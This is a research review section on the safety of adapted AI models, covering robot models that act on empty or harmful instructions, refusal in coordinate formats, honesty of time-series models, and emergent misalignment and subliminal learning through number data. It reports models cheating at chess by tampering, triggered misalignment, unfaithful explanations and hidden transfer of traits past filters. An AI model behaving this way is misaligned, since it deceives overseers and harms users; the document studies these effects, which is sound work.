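Holding still can count as refusal only if a robot model is able to do it. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six robot models an empty instruction in a simulated kitchen. They defined a "non-start" as a run in which the robot completes no task, touches nothing and moves its arm less than 5 cm. Each model had 200 runs, and none produced a non-start. Five of the models completed some task in the scene, at rates between 30.5% and 94%.

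Robot models probably act on impossible instructions because their training data contains no examples of doing nothing. Every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends when the robot has completed the task, and some developers also delete the moments when the robot is motionless. In two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T model, the wording of the instruction determined which task the robot performed but not whether it moved. When told to do something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese", one version completed an unrequested task in 61% of runs and the other in 73%.

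The strict definition matters because an arm can move without touching anything. When the instruction was "do something", a smaller model called SmolVLA touched nothing in 76.5% of runs, but the arm typically travelled about 42 cm. A test based only on contact would have recorded those runs as refusals.

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to make the robots wait:

- Adding the sentence "if no task is given do not move" stopped none of the six models. It also cut SmolVLA's success on ordinary tasks from 75.5% to 1%.
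- A software gate compared the model's first planned movements with those it would make for an empty instruction, and held the arm still if the difference was no larger than random variation. This worked for five models. It cannot stop a harmful task, though, because a clear harmful instruction changes the planned movements just as a harmless one does.
- Fine-tuning GR00T to hold still when the instruction was empty, vague or meaningless eliminated completed tasks in 1,800 runs with such inputs. But the arm often drifted more than 5 cm, and one of the three training runs produced non-starts in only 1 to 57% of cases, depending on the input.

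The fine-tuned models also failed to wait when an instruction named an object that was not there. They completed some other task in 66 to 70% of those runs, about as often as a model without the special training. As in HazardArena, they had learned what the training examples looked like, and they still acted when an instruction resembled an ordinary task.

### When only the purpose is harmful

Some requests are harmful only because of the reason behind them. Turning on a stove is an ordinary task unless someone intends to burn a person with it. In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) attached harmful reasons to five simulated kitchen tasks without changing the tasks. They worded the reasons to imply the harm, state it as a fact or announce it bluntly, and used a harmless reason of similar length as a control.

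The robot model π0.5 completed the task in 97.1% of runs with a harmless reason and in 95.4% to 96.6% with a harmful one, so the stated purpose made almost no difference. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 19 of 20 runs with the bare instruction but in none of 560 with a reason attached, whether harmless or harmful. It had trained on one fixed sentence per task and could not handle a longer one. Without the harmless reasons as a control, its failure on harmful requests would have looked like refusal and made it seem safer than π0.5.

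Separate text filters caught most of the blunt requests and missed most of the implied ones.

Karne and Balaji also checked whether the models' internal states still distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. They trained a simple classifier on those states and measured how often it ranked a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one. Before robot training, it almost always did. After robot training, the figure for implied harm fell by 27 points in OpenVLA-OFT and by 20 in π0.5. The knowledge may have moved to a form that a simple classifier cannot detect, so the fall does not prove that it is gone. A classifier given only the list of words in each instruction also scored 97% or more, so the near-perfect results before robot training may reflect vocabulary more than an understanding of harm.

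### Stopping a task that has already begun

Refusing at the start may not be enough for a robot, because the danger can become clear when it is already holding something. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation in simulation. An ordinary OpenVLA-OFT model began a task, then a version that had learned not to do that task took over. The idea came from text models, which may continue a harmful answer that someone else has started.

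The robot models had a similar weakness. One version had learned to return the robot to its resting position, much like the refusals in HazardArena. It never turned on a forbidden stove when it controlled the robot from the start, but it did so in 97.5% of runs when it took over early in the task and in every run when it took over halfway. When it took over while the robot was carrying a bottle, it did not complete the forbidden placement, but 65% of the mid-task runs had a physical incident, such as a drop. Counting only completed tasks would score dropping the bottle the same as holding it.

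Liu and colleagues trained another version with an explicit alternative for every moment of the forbidden task: keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. Training minimised the sum of two errors,

L = L(hold still on the forbidden task) + L(act normally on the other tasks)

After a takeover, the original model completed the forbidden task in 99.7% of runs. The retrained model completed it in 1.3%, with no recorded drops or falls. It succeeded at permitted tasks 93% to 97% of the time, at most 2.3 points below the original. Without the second term, it could not do any of the permitted tasks.

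The position of the hold-still examples within the task mattered most. When they came only from before the robot closed its gripper, the model refused from the start but completed the forbidden task in about 99% of runs after a takeover. Spreading the same number of examples over the whole task cut this rate to 0.6%.

This is a strong result for a narrow problem. Liu and colleagues tested one model in simulation, with one training run per setting, and chose tasks for which holding still was known to be safe. A robot with an unstable load might need to put it down rather than hold still. The model also learned to avoid particular tasks that the researchers had forbidden in advance, so it did not have to judge whether a new request was harmful.

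### Refusing inside a fixed format

Some models can write a refusal but rarely do so when asked for another kind of output. Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, gave five models 15,401 harmful questions about images in two forms. One form asked for an answer in words, and the other asked the model to mark the answer with a point or a box. In the second form, they counted a response as a refusal if the model declined, returned nothing or marked only irrelevant or safe objects.

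| Kind of harm | Average refusal rate, answer in words | Average refusal rate, point or box |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Social bias | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Danger in a physical setting | 43.8% | 12.7% |

Every model refused less often when it had to mark the image. VisionReasoner-7B, one of these models, writes out its reasoning before marking. On the bias questions, its reasoning favored refusal 64.5% of the time, yet it marked a target in more than 99% of cases. Its failure to refuse was evidently not due to a failure to detect the harmful content.

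To fix this, Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on one of two kinds of refusal. A plain refusal explains the problem in words instead of giving coordinates, so a program that expects coordinates may fail. A placeholder refusal keeps the coordinate format by returning a meaningless box in the corner of the image, and puts the explanation in a label or in the written reasoning.

Plain refusals and placeholders both worked. On direct harm, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate for boxes rose from 9.7% to 96.5% with plain refusals and to 98.6% with placeholders. On physical dangers, which were absent from the training data, it rose from 4.9% to 68.9% with plain refusals and to 89.6% with placeholders. The placeholder version also trained on more refusals, so these results don't show that placeholders are better. With VisionReasoner-7B, where only the type of refusal differed, plain refusals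 did better in five of six tests.

The ability to mark ordinary objects hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests increased. On a separate test of such requests, Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate rose from 15.3% to 24.7% with plain refusals and to 27.0% with placeholders.

Refusal training in words did not carry over to boxes. When Shayegani and colleagues removed the box-format safety examples, Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often in words for two of the three kinds of harm, but its refusal rate for boxes fell to 3% or less on all three. Training with only box-format refusals improved refusal in both formats. A developer who adapts a chat model to produce coordinates or forecasts can't assume that the model's existing refusals will cover the new output. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on biological sequences in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* and found that safety-trained refusals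 depend on the wording of the request rather than on the sequence itself.

A placeholder is useful only if the receiving software recognises it. Otherwise, the software might click on the corner of the screen. Refusal is harder to express with numbers, because every whole number on TxGemma's scale for quantities already stands for a possible measurement. A refusal would need a code outside that scale, and both the model and the software that reads its answers would have to recognise it.

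## Are their statements about the data honest and accurate?

Most requests to an adapted model are harmless questions about data. For example, a nurse might ask for a patient's average heart rate overnight, and the model might reply "72", which may or may not be correct. If the sensor fell off at midnight, a good reply would say that the recording is too incomplete to give an overnight average. If the model says it is 90% sure, the answers it gives with that confidence should be right about 90% of the time. If it says it got 72 by averaging the readings, that explanation may also be false.

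Comparing the number with the recording tests only whether the reply is true. A false reply is not necessarily a lie, because lying usually means asserting something one believes to be false in order to mislead. When ChatTS gave wrong numbers without its statistics program, for example, it probably did not have the correct values. A model may also repeat errors it learned from its training data. Proving a lie would require evidence that the model had the right value and stated a different one, and even that mismatch could come from a fault in turning the value into words.

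Checking whether a model admits ignorance, states confidence that matches its accuracy, and gives the real reasons for its answers comes closer to testing honesty, because it compares the reply with the information the model had. The results still depend partly on ability, since a model that can't detect that a signal is missing can't report it. Whether training on numbers can make a model deceptive in ordinary conversation is a separate question.

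### Checking descriptions against the data

*Decoupling Perception from Description*, a study from August 2026, directly tested whether models' statements about data were true. The study used ordinary code to compute statistics for 2,000 records, half of them single series and half groups of parallel series. Each model was asked to describe every record, and a rule-based program then extracted the numerical claims and compared them with the computed values.

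Precision is the fraction of the model's claims that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the requested properties that it reports correctly. Suppose the prompt asks for the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of a day's temperatures. The model correctly writes that the maximum was 30, but it also writes that the mean was 25 when it was 20. One of its two claims is correct, so its precision is 1/2, and it reported one of the four requested properties correctly, so its recall is 1/4. Leaving out the mean would have raised its precision to 1 without changing its recall.

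The study also gives partial credit. A claim with error e scores

exp(−e² / 2σ²)

where σ sets the tolerance for that statistic. An exact claim scores 1, a claim that is off by σ scores 0.61, and one that is off by 2σ scores 0.14. A precision of 0.348 therefore doesn't mean that 34.8% of the claims were true.

The last column of the table comes from a separate test, which asked for one statistic at a time.

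| Model | Precision of descriptions | Recall of descriptions | Single statistics within 25% of the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-MQA-Mistral-7B (time series) | 0.112 | 0.018 | 8.2% |
| Time-MQA-Qwen-2.5-7B (time series) | 0.348 | 0.024 | 16.4% |
| ChatTS-14B (time series) | 0.235 | 0.094 | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (general) | 0.259 | 0.100 | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.4-nano (general) | 0.270 | 0.097 | 31.2% |
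| Qwen3-4B-Instruct (general, CGTime's source model) | 0.199 | 0.122 | 21.2% |
| CGTime (time series, introduced by the study) | 0.399 | 0.186 | 35.5% |

Time-MQA-Qwen has the second-highest precision, but its score covers only 525 of the 2,000 descriptions. The score excludes the other 1,475 because the program recognised no numerical claim in them. CGTime's score covers 1,999 descriptions.

The descriptions without numbers also account for most of Time-MQA-Qwen's low recall. If recall is a plain average over all descriptions, the 525 with numbers must have averaged about 0.09 (0.024 × 2,000 / 525), close to the general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 0.100. Some of the descriptions without numbers may have made claims in wording the program couldn't recognise. Omission isn't the only problem, though, because Time-MQA-Qwen was also right less often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct when the question asked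 for a single number.

Some of the errors may come from the training data. The Time-MQA project produced about 200,000 question-answer pairs by prompting a language model with real time series. If that language model misread a series, its mistake became the reference answer, and a model that learned the training answers perfectly would repeat it.

Both Time-MQA models also did badly on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions from the project's own collection, averaging 33% and 50%. GPT-4o, a general model, scored 74% on the same questions, and 53% when the researchers removed the time series. The Time-MQA models therefore did worse than GPT-4o did without the data, although replies in the wrong format may explain part of the gap.

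CGTime shows that adaptation can make statements more accurate. It has twice the precision of its source model and beat GPT-5.4-nano on every measure in the table. The example descriptions used to train CGTime contained the same kinds of statistics as the test, and its reward was based on them too. The researchers accept that this familiarity with the task may have helped. Even so, CGTime missed the correct value by more than 25% on nearly two-thirds of the single-statistic questions.

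Numerical scoring also does not check conclusions stated in words. In one published example, CGTime and GPT-5.4-nano described the same five parallel series. CGTime called the system stable, which the researchers judged correct. GPT-5.4-nano reported frequent changes in structure and a raised risk of anomalies. An engineer would probably act on that conclusion before looking at the numbers.

Most of the evidence on the truthfulness of science models concerns text. Herron and colleagues found that general models were more truthful overall than the four science models they tested, but left molecules and genetic sequences for later work. A science model might get more chemistry facts wrong and still correctly describe a molecule it is given, or the reverse.

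### Admitting ignorance

A good test of whether a model admits ignorance would include questions the data can't answer. Researchers might remove the signal, shuffle it, replace it with an unrelated one, or submit a protein sequence containing letters that don't represent amino acids. They would also need to include questions the data can answer, because otherwise a model that always replied "I can't tell" would get a perfect score.

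The scoring has to make guessing risky. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an admission of ignorance earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c points. A model that has probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With c = 0, as on an ordinary accuracy benchmark, it should always guess.

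GPT-4o scored 53% without being given the series. If the multiple-choice questions had four options, blind guessing would average 37.5% across the two kinds of question, so GPT-4o must have picked up clues from the wording. The benchmark measured accuracy, so it counted those answers as successes. An honesty test would have given more credit for pointing out that the series was missing.

CGTime's training gives it little incentive to decline when someone asks for a number it can't determine. The researchers removed every question about a statistic that the record could not support, such as a correlation between channels in a record with only one, so the model was never trained to decline such questions. During reinforcement learning, it could earn credit for accuracy only by putting a number in the required place. A wrong number never scored below zero for accuracy, so a guess could raise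 the accuracy score but not lower it.

The reward for descriptions is different because it includes precision. Leaving out a doubtful number can therefore increase the reward, but a reader can't tell from the omission that the model was uncertain.

TxGemma-Chat refused to explain a clinical-trial prediction, but the refusal is ambiguous. Wang and colleagues, who developed TxGemma, write that its occasional inability to explain a prediction "reveals its knowledge boundaries".

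The model had reason to be cautious. It scored 0.557 at predicting the outcomes of phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety. This means that, given one successful and one unsuccessful trial, it would rank them correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A specialist model scored only 0.576, so the drug's structure and the disease probably contain little information about the outcome.

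But TxGemma-Chat stopped refusing when the prompt was reworded. The new prompt included instructions to reason in five steps before answering and to discuss the drug and the disease, and it ended with "Reasoning:" instead of "Answer:". It added no facts about the drug. TxGemma-Chat wrote that it had no specific information about toxicity, but still concluded that the trial would win approval. If the refusal had depended on what information the model had, new instructions alone should not have removed it.

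### Does confidence match accuracy?

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 200 answers at 90% confidence and 120 of them are right, its accuracy is 60%, so it is overconfident by 30 points. To find out whether adaptation caused this, researchers would have to measure the same gap in the source model.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. One that guessed at balanced yes-or-no questions and always reported 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be useless.

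Most of TxGemma's published scores for yes-or-no predictions don't measure its calibration, because they depend only on how the model ranks molecules. If its probabilities for three molecules changed from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the ranking score would stay the same, but a chemist reading the probabilities would draw very different conclusions.

There is some reason to expect good calibration from training on labels. If a share q of similar molecules cross into the brain and the model gives "yes" a probability of p, the average training loss is

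−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so training pushes the model towards the true frequency. The push weakens once the model starts to memorise individual molecules, because it can then become nearly certain of each training label without getting better at predicting labels for new molecules. TxGemma-Predict went through its training data 12 times, so memorisation is a reasonable worry, though only a calibration test would show whether it happened.

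This argument covers the probability of a label such as (B), but not the words a model uses to describe how sure it is. In one dialogue, TxGemma-Chat wrote that a molecule had "a good chance" of entering the brain, and it scores 0.861 at predicting this. In the clinical-trial example, it called approval "likely", though its score on that task is barely above guessing. Two replies can't establish a pattern, but researchers could collect many such phrases and check how often the predictions behind them are right.

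### TxGemma-Chat's reasons, checked one by one

The dialogue about the brain is a good case for checking an explanation, because the molecule is a known drug. Wang and colleagues gave TxGemma-Chat this string in the trained format:

`C1CN(CCC1(C(=O)NC(CCO)C2=CC=C(C=C2)Cl)N)C3=NC=NC4=C3C=CN4`

The model answered (B), meaning that the molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier. The user then asked for an explanation based on the structure.

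The string describes capivasertib, a breast cancer drug sold as Truqap. The chemical name in the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report Truqap* (2024) describes the same parts joined in the same way: a six-membered ring with an amine and an amide on one carbon, a double ring attached to the first ring's nitrogen, and a side branch with a chlorinated benzene ring and a short alcohol. The only difference is that the name also specifies one of two mirror-image forms.

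TxGemma-Chat first wrote that capivasertib dissolves well in fat because it has several aromatic rings and "a long alkyl chain". The molecule does have the rings, but it has no long alkyl chain (a run of carbon atoms carrying only hydrogen). The longest candidate is three carbons, written C(CCO) in the string, and it ends in an alcohol group, which attracts water.

TxGemma-Chat seems to have counted capivasertib's alcohol group as fat-loving, although chemists chose that group for its polarity. According to Practical Fragments (2013), a blog about drug discovery, the chemists found that they could attach extra groups to the carbon beside the benzene ring, which is where the alcohol is attached. Trying neutral, polar groups there led them to capivasertib, then called AZD5363, which was also more soluble.

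The broader claim about fat has some support. The Chemical Probes Portal's *CAPIVASERTIB* page lists a calculated value of 2.15 on a logarithmic scale, so the uncharged molecule should be about 140 times as concentrated in an oily solvent as in water. That preference for oil is moderate, and the rings could account for it without a long chain.

TxGemma-Chat's second reason was a molecular weight of "around 400", which it called favourable. The European Medicines Agency gives 428.92, so the figure is roughly right. Common rules of thumb put the upper limit for brain drugs between 400 and 500, so capivasertib is near the top of the acceptable range or just above it.

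Next, the model said that the molecule's hydrogen-bond donors and acceptors were "not excessive". These atoms bind to water, which makes it harder for a molecule to enter a fatty membrane. According to the Chemical Probes Portal, the molecule has five donors and eight acceptors. Lipinski's rule of five, a common guide for drugs taken by mouth, allows at most five donors, and guides for brain drugs are usually stricter. Most chemists would probably have listed the donor count as a reason for doubt.

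The last reason was that the molecule has no charged groups at the body's normal acidity. In *The Tale of Truqap Dissolution*, Mann, a scientist at AstraZeneca, calls capivasertib "dibasic", meaning that it has two groups that can pick up a proton and become positively charged. Mann also reports that more than 10 milligrams dissolve in a millilitre of simulated stomach fluid, against about 0.3 in simulated intestinal fluid, as expected of a molecule that becomes charged in acid.

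Blood is much less acidic than the stomach, with a pH of about 7.4. The share of a basic group that is charged there depends on its pKa, a measure of how readily it takes up a proton:

charged share = 1 / (1 + 10^(pH − pKa))

A group with a pKa of 7 would be charged about 28% of the time, and one with a pKa of 8 about 80% of the time. TxGemma-Chat's claim could therefore be mostly right or mostly wrong, depending on the pKa, which the string doesn't contain. The string shows the molecule in its uncharged form, as is usual, and the model may have based its claim only on that.

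The answer may still be right even though its explanation is faulty. The European Medicines Agency classifies capivasertib as having low permeability, but that classification concerns absorption from the gut. The agency's summary of a rat study doesn't list the brain among the tissues with the highest concentrations, so it's unclear how much of the drug entered the brain.

### Do the reasons reflect how the model reached its answer?

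Even if all four reasons had been accurate, they would not have shown that the model used them. TxGemma-Chat wrote its answer, (B), before the explanation, so the text of the explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The explanation may correctly describe what happened inside the network, or it may be a plausible argument for an answer the model reached in some other way.

Wang and colleagues describe such explanations as "a crucial window into the model's decision-making", but they also warn that the explanations are correlations and not necessarily causes. The dialogue is better evidence for the warning than for the first claim.

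TxGemma-Chat's explanation covers much the same points as TxGemma-Predict's list for molecules in general, with the added claim that capivasertib satisfies each one. If the model was filling in a textbook checklist, that could well explain why it described a long alkyl chain that capivasertib doesn't have.

Chemists could test the model's explanation by editing the molecule. If the lack of charge was a real reason for the prediction, adding a permanently charged group should lower the predicted probability of crossing. If changing a feature that the model cited makes no difference, the explanation was wrong about that feature. Another test would be to insert (A) into the conversation as the model's earlier answer and ask for the reasons. If the model argued just as fluently for (A), it would be defending whatever answer was attributed to it.

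Asking for the reasoning first, as in the clinical-trial example, at least allows it to affect the answer, but TxGemma-Chat's reasoning there was thin. The prompt was about alpelisib as a treatment for ovarian cancer. Alpelisib blocks PI3K, a protein that is often overactive in tumours, but TxGemma-Chat never mentioned PI3K. It cited aromatic rings, fluorine atoms and amide groups, which many drugs have, and the need for new cancer treatments, which would apply to any candidate cancer drug.

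Written reasoning can also part ways with the output, as it did when VisionReasoner's reasoning favoured refusal but the model marked a target anyway.

Some training methods make faithful explanations less likely. CGTime learned to reason from steps written by another language model, which had been given the series, the question and the computed answer. The researchers discarded any example whose steps ended in a different value. Later reinforcement learning on these questions rewarded the final number and the format, so a correct number earned the same reward whether or not CGTime had used the stated steps to reach it.

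## Can training on numbers alone change what a model says in words?

Several research groups have fine-tuned chat models only on number sequences and then questioned them in English. Some of these models named a different favourite animal, gave hostile answers or cheated more often at chess. In each case a language model had generated the numbers, which limits how far the results apply to measurements such as temperatures or heart rates.

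### Evil Numbers

Emergent misalignment means that a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples behaves badly in many situations. Betley and colleagues described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), mainly using models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. Those models praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is different from no longer refusing harmful requests, because the questions were harmless.

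One of Betley and colleagues' datasets, Evil Numbers, consists only of number sequences. A language model wrote them under an instruction to be evil, which the researchers left out of the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the dataset has about 15,000 examples, whose prompts share a layout. Each prompt opens with one of nine phrases, such as "Looking at these numbers:", followed by three to eight numbers between 1 and 999 and an instruction to continue the sequence and return only numbers.

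In the usual test for emergent misalignment, a model answers eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

With Evil Numbers, the bad answers depend on the layout of the question. Domingues and colleagues list the dataset as one that needs a trigger, which is a number prompt like those in the training data, placed before each test question. Someone who asked the eight questions without the trigger might find nothing wrong. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) call Evil Numbers an early case of misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data.

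Neither paper measured how often the number-trained models misbehave, but *Conditional misalignment* reports figures for models trained on code. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, cues that suggested a coding task raised its rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training data hid the problem without removing it. Models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on questions without coding cues. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked for answers in a code template, the rate for the 90% mixture rose to 25%.

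Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a reason for this dependence. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training prompts in the original model's internal states. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. This correlation somewhat overstates the method's performance, because it comes from the best-performing layer of each model. When they rewrote training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping the content, misaligned answers fell by about half.

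Li and colleagues did not test number data. If their account also applies to numbers, an ordinary English question would count as very different from a list of integers, and a model trained on Evil Numbers would rarely misbehave without the trigger.

### A preference that passes through filtered numbers

Evil Numbers leaves open whether the numbers themselves carry a meaning, since 666 and 911 have associations that a model could pick up. Cloud and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), designed an experiment to exclude such content. It has four steps:

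1. A copy of a chat model, the teacher, receives a system prompt that gives it a trait, for example that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time.
2. The teacher continues thousands of random number sequences.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on what is left, without the system prompt. The researchers then ask it for its favourite animal.

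The student often names the teacher's animal. A control student, trained on numbers from a copy without the trait, does not show the same shift. Cloud and colleagues also used misaligned teachers, whose students became misaligned from training on numbers alone. Later researchers have filtered the numbers more strictly. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), for instance, removes any sequence containing one of 13 culturally loaded numbers, including 13, 88, 420, 666 and 911.

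van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 sequences per teacher and five training runs per trait. The effect appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and was almost absent in Ministral 8B. It was also uneven within Qwen, where training on numbers from teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers made the student less likely to name those animals. Politicians transferred more strongly. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, and the student of a Trump-loving teacher did so in about 78%.

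Nobody reading the number sequences would have noticed a difference. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell one teacher's numbers from the control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where guessing would score 0.5.

The control students show what training on plain numbers does. About 99% of the Qwen control student's replies about animals were valid answers, the same as before training. It declined to name a favourite politician about 20 to 25% of the time, also as before, while the student with the politician trait declined less often. So training on 10,000 number sequences did not by itself disturb the model's English or make it more willing to discuss politicians. This is a mild test, however, because the model had written the control numbers itself, and real sensor readings would be less familiar to it.

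Subliminal learning can also change what a model does. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model that cheats in a chess environment where a model can win only by tampering with the game. Three students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of the unaltered model and of randomly altered teachers cheated in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number sequences does not by itself explain the increase.

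These students learned from more than the written numbers, because training matched them to the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. Those probabilities hold much more information than the one token it chose. This mattered in a second experiment in the same paper, where the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 sequences partly learned this rule. A student trained only on the chosen numbers needed 4.5 million sequences and still followed it less often.

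| Student | Trait of the teacher that wrote the numbers | Behaviour tested | Comparison | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Loves Donald Trump | Names Trump | 0.06% (control student) | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, teacher's probabilities | French after a woman's name | Answers in French | 0% (prompts with men's names) | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, written numbers only | The same | Answers in French | 0% (prompts with men's names) | 17.0% at its highest |
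| Qwen3.6-27B, teacher's probabilities | Cheats at chess | Tries to cheat | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% |

Traits passed on through numbers can also affect generated images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) passed a favourite animal to a student model through numbers, then used the student to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew that animal more often, but preferences for a colour or style did not carry over.

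### Why one small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that in the simplest case, where the teacher is a slightly changed copy of the student's starting model, one small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about.

A toy model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its number output is a + b, and its "owl score" is a. The teacher and student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises its a to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student is then trained only to reproduce that number. Because a and b contribute equally to the sum, training raises both to 0.5. The student's number output now matches the teacher's, and its owl score has risen from 0 to 0.5.

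In general, let Δ be the small change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let J describe how the number outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step with learning rate η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

step = η · JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

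Δ · step = η · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's step points at least slightly in the teacher's direction unless JΔ is zero, which would mean the trait had no effect on the numbers. If Δ came from a small training step that strengthened the trait, the student's step strengthens it too.

The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same model. In a second toy model whose number output is b alone, copying the number 1 would raise b and leave the owl score at 0. Language models also differ in how they happen to connect numbers and animals. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this limit in *Beyond Owls* with a teacher that was good at counting letters. Training on its answers to unrelated questions made a student from the same Qwen model better at counting letters, but a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

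The proof covers a single training step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studies training over many steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network had three outputs with no meaning. The student learned to copy only those three, on images of random noise, and never trained on a digit. It still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

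The training steps that taught the student to copy the meaningless outputs also pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of less than 0.01. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, the student copied its teacher as well as before but recognised only 10% of digits. The component was tiny but consistent in direction, and it produced the whole effect, at least in this small network.

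### What the student picks up, and when it fails

In language models, the trait may pass from teacher to student as a steering vector, a fixed direction that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal state. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the average shift the owl-style system prompt causes in the teacher points in a similar direction to the average shift training causes in the student. Undoing the student's shift along its direction removed more than half of the trait. Steering also predicted failures, since preferences for four animals that it could not produce in the model did not transfer through numbers either.

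Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found such a match only in students of teachers they had steered directly, not in students of prompted teachers. Their result may conflict less with that of Blank and colleagues than it appears to, because they compared the student with a direction taken from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the shift caused by the teacher's own system prompt.

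Their other experiment supports the idea that the connections are accidental. They added random noise to a model's weights before copying it to make the teacher and the student. If meaningful associations carried the trait, the noise should have obscured them and weakened the effect. Instead, the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama.

The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it peaks at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappears when training updates every weight. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning in three models. The system prompt matters as much. Qwen named the wolf 8.9% of the time at baseline. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a wolf-loving model, it did so 50.4% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in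 training, and 12.9% of the time with an empty system prompt.

Calling subliminal learning an artifact may be too strong. Nief and colleagues saw none in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe reached nearly 100% for the target animal in Llama 3.1 8B after searching for good training settings and using three times as many sequences. A negative result can therefore be due simply to the wrong settings. *Homeopathic Learning* reports that diluting the data with clean number sequences can strengthen the effect, so dilution is not a dependable remedy. Adding data also meant more training steps in those experiments, which may explain part of the increase.

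### Measured, synthetic and model-written data

We searched the literature and found no test of emergent misalignment or subliminal learning on models adapted to time series, tables or sensor signals, so what follows is inferred from the experiments above.

**Measured data**, such as thermometer readings, should not transmit a trait in this way, because it doesn't come from a changed copy of the student and so carries no hidden change Δ. Numbers with cultural associations are unlikely to matter either. A heart-rate file contains many 66s and 88s, but nobody chose them to express anything. Training on measured data can still cause forgetting or weaken refusals, since neither effect requires a teacher.

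*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a prompted model selects examples from existing data instead of writing new ones. The selected examples can then carry the prompted model's bias. Researchers demonstrated this on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but a developer who let a language model pick the "best" sensor recordings would be doing something similar.

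Synthetic series written by a language model could carry a trait from that model, and so could model-written table rows. Series generated from a formula, such as a sine wave plus noise, have no teacher model, and neither do measured data.

Traits probably enter adapted models more often through model-written text than through numbers. Language models wrote the question-answer pairs of Time-MQA, the reasoning steps for CGTime and most of the notes for CoCo. Such text can pass on traits even when its content is harmless. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), student models trained on faithful paraphrases by a dolphin-loving teacher model chose dolphins about 19 percentage points more often, even when the text contradicted that preference. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) transferred misalignment through a teacher's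 answers to harmless prompts. The training data affected how much misalignment was transferred, while the teacher determined which kinds of task showed it most.

The effect requires the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to share a starting model, which limits the risk. A Llama-based forecaster trained on text written by a GPT model should learn little beyond what the text openly contains. The risk is greater when developers use one model to write training data for another built from the same starting model.

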